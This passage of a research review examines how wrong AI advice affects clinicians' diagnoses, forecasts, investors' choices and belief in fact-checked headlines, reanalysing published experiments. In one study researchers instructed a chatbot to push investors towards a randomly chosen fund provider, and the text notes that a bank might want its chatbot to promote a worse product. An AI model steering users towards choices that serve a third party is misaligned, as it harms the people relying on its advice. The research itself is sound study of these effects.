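People who saw the wrong output made the corresponding mistake 54% of the time, but people in the comparison group, who never saw it, still made that mistake 42% of the time. Most of the errors that followed wrong advice would probably have happened without it, so the 54% figure alone would overstate the computer's effect.

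In three of the four experiments, participants read electrocardiograms (tracings of the heart's electrical activity) with or without a computer's wrong interpretation. In the fourth, nurses looked for mistakes in orders for children's drug infusions, and the experiment compared computer-generated orders with handwritten ones. It doesn't fit well with the others because the nurses were checking a document and received no advice.

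Computer readings of electrocardiograms have also misled doctors outside experiments. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of tracings that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, a common heart rhythm disorder. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary treatment with drugs that control the rhythm or prevent clots. It is unknown how many of the clinicians who accepted the label would have read the tracing correctly on their own.

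### False alarms in prescribing

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) tested the alerts that doctors see most often, which pop up when they order a drug. They recruited 120 medical students in the last two years of their degrees and gave each one nine invented patients. Each patient came with a list of drugs to prescribe, one of which was dangerous for that patient.

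The system gave no alerts for three of the patients, flagged the dangerous drug for another three, and flagged a safe drug instead of the dangerous one for the remaining three.

| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed to catch the dangerous drug | 49% | 8% | 78% |
| Left out a safe drug | 7% | 5% | 64% |

The researchers had told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and to always double-check them. The students could consult a standard drug reference from the alert, and were instructed to follow the reference if the two disagreed. Most of the students who received a false alarm still dropped the safe drug.

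The students gave no answer before the alert, so the experiment did not record reversals directly. But only 7% left out a safe drug when the system gave no alert, so nearly all of them would have prescribed it correctly without the false alarm. The false alarm therefore accounts for about 57 of the 64 percentage points. This figure approximates a rate of harmful reversal, and it is very high, but the participants were students, and the alert required them to either remove the drug or type a reason for keeping it.

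The missing alerts also did harm, even though they gave students no wrong recommendation to follow. Students working without an alert system missed about half of the dangerous drugs, while those using a system that failed to flag them missed more than three-quarters. They seem to have taken the lack of an alert as a sign that the prescription was safe.

### Twenty-eight experts and a 25% threshold

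The pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* provides the clearest count of harmful reversals by specialists. The participants were 25 pathologists, two residents and one other member of a pathology staff, and more than half had over 15 years' experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images of stained tissue. Pathologists do this before sending a sample for genetic testing, because a sample with too few tumour cells can produce a false negative.

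Each expert judged 20 images alone and then, at least two weeks later, judged the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. The estimates, including the wrong ones, were the real output of a working cell detector. The researchers had trained it on only one of the three image collections they used, so it was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

The researchers counted an estimate of the share of tumour cells as right if it was on the same side of 25% as the true figure, 25% being the minimum for one type of DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, the experts switched to the AI's side of 25%. The switch corrected a wrong answer in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38.

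The 7% rate usually quoted from this experiment understates the risk from each wrong suggestion, because it is a share of all 560 estimates, including those for which the AI was on the correct side of the line. The paper does not report how often the AI was on the wrong side. If it was on the wrong side for four of the 20 images, the experts received 112 wrong suggestions and made a harmful reversal after 34% of them. If it was on the wrong side for six, the rate was 23%. Even these rates would understate how often experts abandoned a correct judgment, because some experts would have been wrong about those images before they saw the AI's suggestion.

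The same gap weakens the paper's remark that pathologists were reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted them. That remark is based on only 67 estimates having crossed the line, but without the number of disagreements, we can't tell whether 67 is a small share or a large one.

The AI may not have caused all 38 harmful reversals, because no group judged the images twice without its help. Pathologists are known to disagree about tumour percentages, and an expert who says 27% one day could easily say 23% two weeks later. If the true figure is 30% and the AI's estimate is 20%, that change counts as a harmful reversal even if the expert ignored the AI.

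Harmful reversals outnumbered helpful ones by nine, a difference that could be due to chance. On average, the experts' estimates were still more accurate with the AI than when they worked alone. Their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with a time limit.

These results are compatible because they measure different things. Suppose the true figure is 60%, the expert first says 80%, and the AI's estimate leads the expert to lower that to 65%. The error falls by 15 points, but no reversal occurs because every number is above 25%. If the true figure is instead 30% and the expert goes from 35% to 24% after seeing the AI's estimate, the error grows by only one point, but the answer changes from right to wrong. Average accuracy can therefore improve while the decisions that affect patients get worse. Most of the harmful reversals probably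 didn't involve errors this small, however, because the estimates were off by an average of 23.6 points.

The experts seemed somewhat able to tell good advice from bad. When the AI's estimate was closer to the truth than their own, they gave it a weight of 0.74 in their final answers, compared with 0.26 for their own first estimate. When the AI's estimate was further from the truth, they gave it a weight of 0.30. The missing comparison group could again explain part of this difference. A second look at an image will often bring an expert closer to the truth, and when the AI's estimate is near the truth, that movement looks like following its advice.

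### Mammograms

Articles on automation bias in medicine often cite a more alarming experiment. For *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale used to decide what a patient needs next. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from an AI system but the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

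| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), an announcement from the Radiological Society of North America, says that the very experienced group averaged more than 15 years' experience. Thomas Dratsch, the lead author, said in the announcement that he was surprised that even these radiologists were affected.

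The experiment can't show how often wrong suggestions talked inexperienced radiologists out of correct ratings, because the radiologists did not rate the mammograms before seeing the suggestions. The 60-point gap in the first row adds the benefit of right suggestions to the harm of wrong ones, and only the harm could include such cases. For example, if inexperienced radiologists working alone would have chosen the correct category 50% of the time, then right suggestions raised their score by 30 points and wrong ones lowered it by 30.

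The radiologists also saw ten correct suggestions first, which gave them a reason to trust the system, as *Augmentation or erosion?* notes. The suggestions were then deliberately wrong in 30% of the remaining cases. The experiment is good evidence that suggestions strongly influence radiologists, including senior ones, but it is a poor basis for estimating how many correct readings a real product would lead them to abandon.

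### X-rays and a poor AI

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) recorded the initial judgements of 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers on whether X-rays of arms and hands showed something abnormal. The participants then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, followed by its verdict and its percentage confidence. The AI had done well on its original test images but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in the study.

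After seeing the verdict, students said they had changed their minds 32.7% of the time, compared with 19.3% for qualified radiographers. The researchers compared accuracy before any AI feedback with accuracy after all of it:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Students | +13.0 points | −9.6 points |
| Qualified radiographers | +14.7 points | −4.3 points |

The qualified radiographers gained about as much from correct advice as the students did and lost less than half as much to wrong advice, which suggests that they were better at telling which advice to take. If they had just been less willing to take advice, they would also have gained less from correct advice.

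That conclusion is fragile. Each radiographer saw only three examinations, and the qualified group's final accuracy when the AI was wrong is based on just 39 decisions. Participants gave their first answers image by image but responded to the AI's verdict on the whole examination, so the initial and final scores don't cover quite the same task. About four in ten participants did the study on a phone. The figures also show only the net change in accuracy.

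### Doctors with language models

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians registered in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual medical resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

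Three doctors scored each physician's diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group the physician was in. Physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7) for diagnostic reasoning and 18.3 points for the physicians' first-choice diagnosis.

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained an error. If the errors did not affect the other three, the loss on the cases with errors was about twice the average, or roughly 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the first-choice diagnosis. The physicians were free to ignore the recommendations, so the training did not fully protect them.

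But the trial had no group that worked without ChatGPT. Like the mammography experiment, it compared bad advice with good advice. Some physicians who received bad advice may have abandoned a correct diagnosis. Others may have had no diagnosis in mind and only missed the help that good advice would have given them, so they did worse than colleagues with good advice but no worse than they would have done without the AI.

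In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, based on cases the researchers had chosen for their difficulty. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and produced possible diagnoses. The doctors could see these during the conversation in 140 consultations but not in the other 120, so the researchers could count how often doctors reached the assistant's wrong answer without having seen it.

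In 51 consultations, doctors could see a main suggestion from the assistant that was wrong, and their first diagnosis matched it in 29 (57%). In another 47, the wrong suggestion was hidden, and the doctor's diagnosis matched it in 19 (40%). After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, the matching rate was 17 percentage points higher when doctors could see the wrong suggestion, but the difference was not statistically significant (confidence interval −2.7 to +36.8).

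So the 57% figure mostly reflects hard cases that lead doctors and the AI to the same mistake. The best estimate of the AI's own effect is much smaller, but the trial was too small to rule out either no effect or a very large one.

The published counts also allow a rough look at correct answers. If a doctor's correct first diagnosis always counted as a match when the assistant was correct too, the results break down like this:

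| Doctor's first diagnosis was right | Suggestion hidden | Suggestion visible |
|---|---|---|
| When the assistant was right | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |
| When the assistant was wrong | 14 of 47 (30%) | 6 of 51 (12%) |

Visible advice raised accuracy by about 18 points when it was right and lowered it by about 18 points when it was wrong. The advice seems to have influenced doctors about equally in both cases, which would mean they had little ability to tell good advice from bad. The bottom row rests on only 20 correct diagnoses in total, so it is a rough indication.

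The assistant was right more often than it was wrong, so the doctors benefited overall. They could submit up to three diagnoses, and the correct one was among them in 75% of assisted consultations and 65% of unassisted ones. For the first diagnosis alone, the rates were 56% and 51%, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper lists Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant, as an author affiliation. The trial took place in spring 2025 and the assistant ran on GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, so a current system would probably give fewer wrong suggestions.

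*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) recorded doctors' diagnoses before they saw the AI's advice. Twenty-eight physicians at a hospital in Chengdu each used admission records to diagnose five patients with rare blood diseases. They answered first on their own, again after seeing the ten diagnoses that OpenAI's o1 model listed as most likely, and a third time after reading its reasoning.

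The list raised the scores of doctors who were not blood specialists enough that they no longer differed measurably from the specialists' scores. The specialists did not improve significantly. Reading the model's reasoning added no significant benefit for either group.

When the correct diagnosis was missing from the list, the odds that a physician would fail to improve were about 46 times as high. The researchers grouped physicians whose answers stayed the same with those whose answers got worse, so this figure does not measure harm separately. It mainly shows that a list without the right answer rarely helps people find it. The size of the effect is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from about 6 to nearly 5,900.

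Physicians also rated the output much lower when it was wrong, but they did so after the researchers had revealed the true diagnosis. The ratings therefore don't show whether physicians could spot the errors.

### Experience

In most of these experiments, more experienced clinicians relied less on advice. The pathology researchers sorted participants into four bands of experience and measured reliance on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliance was 0.06 lower with each step up in experience, so someone with more than 15 years' experience relied on the AI about 0.18 less than someone with under five. Only two of the 28 participants had under five years' experience. Participants who were more confident in their unaided estimates also relied on the AI slightly less.

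Relying less on all advice also means missing good suggestions, as the dermatology professionals in Liu's reanalysis did. *Stuck on Suggestions* raises the same concern about experienced pathologists. The X-ray study is the best sign that experience can make people better at telling good advice from bad as well as more cautious, but its numbers are small.

In the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists did much better than junior ones when the AI's suggestion was wrong and about equally well when it was right. They may have been better at resisting bad suggestions, but they may also have been right more often to begin with. Separating these explanations would require the radiologists' readings without AI.

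Less experienced clinicians often gain the most from AI because they make more mistakes for it to correct. This was true of the non-specialists in the blood disease study. In the consultation trial, the doctors who did worst without help improved by about 35 points with the assistant, while the best doctors did not measurably improve. Goddard found in older research that inexperienced users made more errors because of automation but also improved the most overall. Keeping AI away from junior doctors would protect the group it misleads most often, but that group would also lose the most help.

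### Time pressure and difficult cases

The pathologists judged half of the images under a ten-second countdown. They made 19 harmful reversals in 280 estimates with the countdown, and the same number in 280 without it. But they gave the AI's advice somewhat more weight with the countdown (0.54) than without it (0.48).

*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the same experiment, covers only the harmful reversals. In these cases, estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 without it, and reliance on the AI was 0.65 compared with 0.58. The researchers concluded that time pressure makes automation bias more severe but not more common. With 19 reversals in each condition, the data barely support the claim about severity and can't establish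 the one about frequency, since a moderate difference in frequency could easily have gone undetected.

*Stuck on Suggestions* cites one study in which people depended more on automation under time pressure and another in which they depended on it less. The countdown is also a poor imitation of hospital work, where pressure comes from the number of samples waiting. In the consultation trial, doctors who had handled more cases in the previous two hours seemed to benefit less from the assistant, but this too could be chance.

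Neither interruptions nor complexity made a clear difference in the prescribing experiment. The researchers varied complexity by giving students either 6 or 17 pieces of information about a patient. Perhaps the simpler cases were already hard enough, since students with no alerts missed 46% of the dangerous drugs in them.

In the consultation trial, the assistant's effect seemed to depend heavily on how difficult the case was. The assistant raised accuracy by about 44 points on the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by about 8 points on the easiest quarter. This fits the idea that advice does most harm where people would have been right without it. But the researchers defined a case as easy if the unassisted doctors got it right, and on average only three unassisted doctors saw each case. If all three happened to be right, the case counted as easy, and the assisted doctors could only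 match them or do worse. Chance would therefore produce some of this pattern, and the researchers treat the pattern as a lead for further research.

### Setting the gains beside the losses

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, cites a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals. It reports that correct AI support raised the probability of an accurate decision tenfold and that incorrect support made people less accurate than they were without AI. A probability can rise tenfold only if it starts at 10% or lower, so the figure probably refers to odds. For someone who is right half the time, multiplying the odds by ten raises accuracy to about 91%.

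Three of the experiments above report accuracy without advice, with correct advice and with wrong advice, so we can use them to estimate how often an AI must be right to do more good than harm. If correct advice raises accuracy by *g* points and wrong advice lowers it by *l*, the AI helps on balance when it is right in more than *l*/(*g* + *l*) of cases.

| Experiment | Gain from correct advice | Loss from wrong advice | AI must be right in more than |
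|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribing (catching the dangerous drug) | 41 points | 29 points | 41% of cases |
| X-rays (all participants) | 13 points | 5 points | 26% of cases |
| Consultations (first diagnosis) | 18 points | 18 points | about 50% of cases |

By this measure, the poor X-ray AI and the consultation assistant were both worth having, even though the X-ray AI was right on only 57% of examinations and the assistant in only about 62% of cases.

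The calculation assumes that people would respond to advice the same way however accurate the AI was. It also treats all errors as equal, and the first row leaves out false alarms. Students in the prescribing experiment made 320 errors of all kinds without alerts, 132 with correct alerts and 597 with wrong ones. On those totals, the system would have to work correctly for about 60% of patients to reduce errors overall.

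Whether that is the better threshold depends on how each kind of error affects patients. A clinical pharmacist rated the dangerous drug as potentially lethal in one of the nine cases and as a serious risk in five others. Leaving out a safe drug could cause anything from a minor inconvenience to untreated disease. Overestimating the share of tumour cells in a sample is also generally worse than underestimating it, because a genetic test on a sample with too few tumour cells may miss a mutation and lead to the wrong treatment.

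## Wrong AI advice in forecasting and estimation

Unlike most diagnoses, a probability forecast is not simply right or wrong. A forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 80% has not necessarily made a mistake if the day stays dry, because the forecast allowed for a dry day one time in five. Wrong advice also usually shifts a forecast part of the way, say from 80% to 65%, rather than reversing it. Counting harmful reversals would miss most of this damage, so researchers score how good each probability was.

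### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, averaged over all forecasts. The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, the worst possible score is 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance to an event that does happen. The forecaster's Brier score, where lower is better, is (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04. If an AI had first talked the forecaster down to 50%, the score would have been (0.5 − 1)², or 0.25. Someone who knew nothing about the event could get the same score by answering 50%, even though the forecaster would not have predicted the wrong outcome.

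Counting how often people cross the 50% line is a poor measure of how much wrong advice harms their forecasts. If the event happens, someone who went from 80% to 55% stayed on the right side of the line, but their Brier score got worse by 0.16. That is more than the 0.10 increase for someone who crossed the line by going from 55% to 45%.

A single outcome can also make bad advice look good. Suppose 80% was exactly the right probability, given everything anyone could have known:

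| | Event happens (80% of the time) | Event doesn't happen (20%) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Moves to 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The advice worsens the average score by 0.09, but one time in five it appears to have helped. A researcher would need nearly 30 independent forecasts of this kind to clearly distinguish the average loss from luck, and more if the advice had shifted people's forecasts less.

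To show that advice made a good forecast worse, a study has to record the forecast before and after the advice and have a standard for judging both. Most research on AI advice in forecasting and investment lacks one of these or reports only averages.

### An assistant designed to forecast badly

In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues gave some forecasters a deliberately poor assistant. In November 2023, they asked people recruited online to forecast six numbers for the end of December, and analysed 991 participants' answers. Everyone had to send at least one message to a chatbot in another window, but could then ignore it.

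Two groups used OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo. For one group, the researchers instructed the model to reason like a "superforecaster", a person with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. They told it to start from the base rate, meaning how often similar things had happened before, and to state its uncertainty. For the other group, they told it to be overconfident and to neglect base rates. A comparison group used an older, weaker model instructed not to give forecasts.

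The researchers also asked both versions of GPT-4-Turbo for their own forecasts. The table shows the errors in these forecasts, followed by the average error of the people in each group. Lower numbers are better. The researchers trimmed extreme errors and put the rest on a common scale so they could average errors in dollars with errors in numbers of migrants.

| Question | Good assistant alone | Bad assistant alone | People without AI forecasts | People with good assistant | People with bad assistant |
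|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones Transportation Average | −6% | +13% | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | +20% | +471% | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Computing power of the Bitcoin network | −49% | +57% | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights in a day | −4% | +46% | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| AI papers posted in a month | −55% | +322% | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Roubles per US dollar | −15% | +70% | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
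| All six | | | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

The bad assistant's own forecasts were further off on every question, but people who used it had 28% less error than the comparison group. The good assistant reduced error by 24%, and the difference between the two reductions could be due to chance.

The Bitcoin question explains much of this. Some participants seem to have confused the network's computing power with the price of a bitcoin, which is a far smaller number. The median answer in the group with the bad assistant was about 100,000 times higher than in the other groups, which made it much closer to the truth. Without that question, which the researchers had not planned to drop, people did worse with the bad assistant (average error 0.47) than with the good one (0.40), but still better than the comparison group, whose chatbot gave no forecasts (0.67).

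One likely reason is that many participants had little idea of the answer. Someone guessing how many flights take off in a day can easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and a figure 46% too high is at least the right order of magnitude. Schoenegger and colleagues also suspect that discussing the numbers with a capable model made people think harder, even when its advice was poor. Participants may also have seen better forecasts than the ones in the table, because the model's answers varied and people asked it their own questions.

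The bad assistant did not measurably improve people's forecasts on the question where its own forecast was furthest off. It predicted nearly six times the true number of migrant arrivals, and people who used it were about as inaccurate as the comparison group, while the good assistant halved the error. On the rouble question, people with the bad assistant were slightly less accurate than people without AI forecasts, though the difference could be due to chance.

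The median forecasts, which the researchers used to test whether AI spoils the "wisdom of the crowd", show a clearer sign of harm. With the Bitcoin question left out, the error of the medians was 0.15 in the comparison group, 0.11 with the good assistant and 0.28 with the bad one. So the bad assistant nearly doubled the error of the median, even though it reduced the average person's error. This is possible because a few wild guesses add a lot to the average error but hardly affect the median forecast. An assistant that prevents wild guesses but pushes everyone in the same direction will therefore reduce the average error and make the median less accurate, and all six of the bad assistant's own forecasts were too high. With the Bitcoin question included, the group with the bad assistant had the most accurate medians, so the researchers drew no firm conclusion.

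The experiment cannot show how many good forecasts the bad assistant made worse, because participants gave no forecast before consulting it. The experiment also had no group without a chatbot. The researchers found that stronger and weaker forecasters gained about equally, but they judged skill partly by Brier scores on three yes-or-no questions, too few to identify people whose forecasts were reliably good.

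### Investors who say they prefer human advice

*Ненавидите нейросети?*, a Russian news report (Antipov, 2026), describes three experiments by the psychologists Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes in which more than 1,250 people could win or lose real money. Most said at the start that they would rather get financial advice from a human than from an AI. Participants then made a provisional investment, saw a recommendation from a randomly assigned human or AI adviser, and could change the amount.

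Participants moved about as far towards the AI's advice as towards the human's. In one of the experiments, people who trusted AI less were more likely to choose a human adviser, but the AI's advice influenced them no less when they got it.

Musso's 2023 conference poster, *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, reports two experiments, in which 138 and 578 people invested over 32 and 26 rounds respectively. The average weight of advice, or the share of the distance that people moved towards the recommendation, was 0.43. People mildly preferred human advisers, with an average of about 57 in the first experiment on a scale where 50 meant indifference and 100 a strong preference for a human. Those with strong preferences gave more weight to the kind of adviser they preferred. In a 2024 conference abstract of the same title, Musso concludes that different psychological factors drive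 the choice of an adviser and the use of its advice.

These experiments show that the AI influenced people but not that it harmed them, because the psychologists did not test whether its recommendations were accurate or profitable. The right amount to invest also depends on how much risk a person wants to take, so it may be hard to judge whether someone's first decision was good.

In three experiments with 1,176 people and real payments, Merkle's *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) found that participants followed recommendations from ChatGPT more often than those from a financial professional, yet most picked the professional when they could choose. The AI's advantage shrank when participants saw how the investments were doing along the way. Merkle attributes this to outcomes distracting people from the quality of the advice. Like forecasters, investors have trouble judging advice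 by its results, because a good recommendation can still lose money.

Other research finds more resistance to AI advice. The University of Auckland's *Do people trust AI on financial decisions?* (2024) describes a survey in which 3,600 people in the United States imagined getting stock market advice. They were generally less likely to follow it if they knew AI was involved. Imagined decisions may be a poor guide to real ones. But the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* also reports a strong advantage for human advice, in a meta-analysis that separates people who only evaluate advice from those who have to act on it.

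### A choice with a right answer

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) avoided the problem of luck by giving investors a choice whose right answer didn't depend on the market. Participants first decided how much to put into an index fund each period, then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index but had different fees. One provider charged a lower commission on each purchase, and the other charged a lower percentage of the final value.

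Suppose provider A charges 1 per purchase and 6% of the final value, while provider B charges 4 per purchase and 2% of the final value. When someone pays in 100 at a time, A invests 99 of it and B invests 96. If the index stays flat, the investor gets back 93.06 from A and 94.08 from B. Any rise or fall in the index changes both amounts by the same percentage, so B is always better for this person. For someone who pays in 50 at a time, A is always better, returning 46.06 against B's 45.08 if the index stays flat.

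Some participants chose between two providers without advice. Others could talk to a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which the researchers instructed to promote one of the providers, picked at random. Compared with no advice, the share of people choosing the better provider was 23.6 percentage points higher when the chatbot promoted that provider and 29.3 points lower when it promoted the worse one.

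Of these studies, this one comes closest to measuring how often bad advice turns a good decision into a bad one. Participants didn't choose a provider before getting advice, so the researchers couldn't see anyone change their mind. But because the researchers assigned people to groups at random, a fall of 29.3 points means that at least 29 in every 100 people would have chosen the better provider on their own but chose the worse one after the bad advice. Some of them would have been right only by guessing, since the fees made the better provider hard to spot.

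By the break-even calculation used for the medical experiments, this chatbot would do more good than harm only if it promoted the better provider more than about 55% of the time. An honest and competent adviser should easily exceed that, but a bank that profits from the worse product might not want its chatbot to. Telling participants that the chatbot came from a bank with a financial interest in their choice did not measurably reduce its influence.

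Human advisers who earned a commission also swayed people in both directions, but less than the bank's chatbot did. The chatbot raised the share of good choices by 9.9 percentage points more than they did when promoting the better provider, and lowered it by 13.6 points more when promoting the worse one. Participants who worked as financial advisers narrowed the gap but did not close it.

### Evidence from real investors and professionals

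Trading records show how chatbots affect people's decisions in ordinary use, outside experiments that assign the advice. In *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, Baldinger (2026) studied customers of a US wealth management platform that introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024, linking their questions and the AI's answers to their later trades. Starting to use the assistant raised investment in index funds relative to individual stocks by 7.6 percentage points.

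Baldinger judged portfolios by "return loss", the expected return that investors give up by diversifying too little for the risk they take. Like the choice between fund providers, this measure does not depend on whether a particular stock happened to do well. Return loss fell by 0.43 percentage points on average and by 1.01 points among investors with less diversified portfolios. This is good evidence that the assistant helped overall. But the effects varied widely, and the assistant may still have talked some well-diversified investors into worse portfolios.

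*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment at a European savings bank. Customers followed investment advice more when a human banker had the final say over the AI's recommendation than when it came from the AI alone. The bankers' involvement did not make the advice worse, but customers were more willing to follow it largely because of the emotional appeal of having a banker involved. If so, a banker who passed on a wrong recommendation would probably make customers more likely to follow that too.

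People may become more cautious when they can see an algorithm's record. *A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use* followed 401 people who made financial predictions outside the laboratory over 18 days. They tended to use the algorithm's advice less when it was inaccurate. That would limit the damage from an adviser that is often wrong, but it helps less when forecast outcomes take years to arrive.

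Among professional forecasters, the better-documented problem is ignoring good advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which professionals discounted algorithmic advice more than laypeople did and were less accurate as a result. In the paper's own experiment on personal finance, people who considered themselves experts accepted less of the AI's advice as the session went on. All of the advice was sound, and participants never learned whether they or the AI had been right, so bad experiences with the AI cannot explain the decline. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the decline to the effort of repeatedly weighing the advice against one's own judgment.

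## Fact-checks that call true claims false

A wrong fact-check can lead readers to reject a true claim they believed or accept a false claim they had rightly doubted. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) call doubting a true claim "incorrect rejection" and believing a false one "incorrect acceptance". They argue that efforts against misinformation deal almost entirely with incorrect acceptance, although a meta-analysis of 67 papers found that people are worse at recognising true news than false news.

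### How an accurate fact-checker can harm belief in true news

Suppose a reader sees 100 true headlines and 100 false ones and judges 70 of each correctly. An AI marks every false headline as false, but it also marks 40 of the true ones as false. It is right about 160 of the 200 headlines, or 80%, and all its errors run in one direction. If the reader's errors are independent of the AI's and the reader switches in half of their disagreements, the results are:

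| | Right before | Harmful reversals | Helpful reversals | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 true headlines | 70 | 14 | 9 | 65 |
| 100 false headlines | 70 | 0 | 15 | 85 |
| All 200 | 140 | 14 | 24 | 150 |

The reader's overall accuracy rises from 70% to 75%, but the reader now believes fewer true headlines. The AI is right about only 60% of true headlines, compared with the reader's 70%, so switching to its answers makes the reader less accurate on those headlines. The AI's perfect record on false headlines more than offsets this loss.

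The total also depends on what share of the headlines are true. Many experiments use equal numbers of true and false headlines, but most news that people see is true. If 900 of 1,000 headlines were true, the same AI would be right 64% of the time, and the reader's accuracy would fall from 70% to 67%. With these habits, the AI does more harm than good when more than three-quarters of the headlines are true.

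Researchers often summarise such results as *discernment*, the share of true headlines people believe minus the share of false headlines they believe. In the example, discernment rises from 40 to 50 points even though belief in true news falls, so a study needs to report the two shares separately.

### Forty headlines and ChatGPT

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) tested a fact-checker of this kind by showing 40 real political headlines, half of them true, to 2,159 people in the United States. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. One group saw a ChatGPT fact-check under every headline, another could press a button to reveal it, a third saw fact-checks written by people, and a control group saw only the headlines.

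ChatGPT then ran on GPT-3.5, and its answers to "Do you think that this is likely to be true?" came out as follows:

| | "True" | Unsure | "False" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 | 18 |

When ChatGPT gave a definite verdict, it was right 21 times out of 25, or 84%. All four errors called a true headline false. (*Beyond AI advice*, which reanalysed the data, puts the model's accuracy at 52% because it counts every "unsure" as an error.)

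Among people who had to see the fact-checks, discernment was 4.5 points lower than in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −10.0 to +0.9). The harm was clearer for the four true headlines that ChatGPT had called false, where belief was 12.8 points lower (interval 6.9 to 18.7 points lower).

The experiment only compared groups, but as in the experiment with fund providers, random assignment lets us calculate a minimum for the harm. At least 13 in every 100 judgments of the mislabelled headlines were wrong but would have been right without ChatGPT. The share must be higher among people who would have believed those headlines. The loss averages about 2.6 points over all 20 true headlines.

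Belief in the two false headlines that ChatGPT was unsure about was 9.1 points higher than in the control group (interval 1.7 to 16.4). This is surprising because earlier research suggested that people treat an uncertain fact-check as a sign that a claim is false. Perhaps participants who had seen ChatGPT reject most false headlines took anything milder as approval. Wack and Warren cite a similar finding that putting warning labels on some false headlines made the unlabelled ones seem more accurate. But with only two headlines, the cause could easily be their content. ChatGPT's uncertainty about the 13 true headlines had no clear effect on belief.

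ChatGPT's correct verdicts did little to offset these losses. Their one clear benefit was that people became 11 points more willing to share true headlines that ChatGPT had confirmed. But people also became 10 points more willing to share false headlines when ChatGPT gave an uncertain verdict.

When the fact-checks were optional, average discernment was almost the same as in the control group. About half the participants opened nearly all of them and the rest opened only a few. When ChatGPT correctly called a headline false, people who opened the fact-check were 29 points more likely to believe the headline than people who didn't. Because people chose which fact-checks to open, this difference doesn't show that the fact-checks backfired. People may have opened them for headlines they already believed, hoping for confirmation, and then ignored the answer. But they seem to have accepted some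 answers, since people who opened a fact-check were 17 points less likely to believe a true headline that ChatGPT had called false.

The human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points, almost entirely by raising belief in true headlines. However, they differed from ChatGPT's in more than who wrote them. Each human fact-check opened by stating plainly that the claim was true or false and commented on the publisher's reliability, whereas ChatGPT confirmed only three of the 20 true headlines. The researchers also ran the human group a year later and did not tell participants who had written the fact-checks. Still, the result suggests that readers doubt a lot of true news and will believe it if someone confirms it, which ChatGPT rarely did.

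DeVerna and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT did worse on the true headlines because they were more recent. A model can't confirm events that happened after its training unless it can look them up. Current chatbots can search the web, so the 2023 verdicts are weak evidence of how often they call true news false. The experiment is better evidence of how readers react when a chatbot does this.

### Explanations, source passages and arguments for both sides

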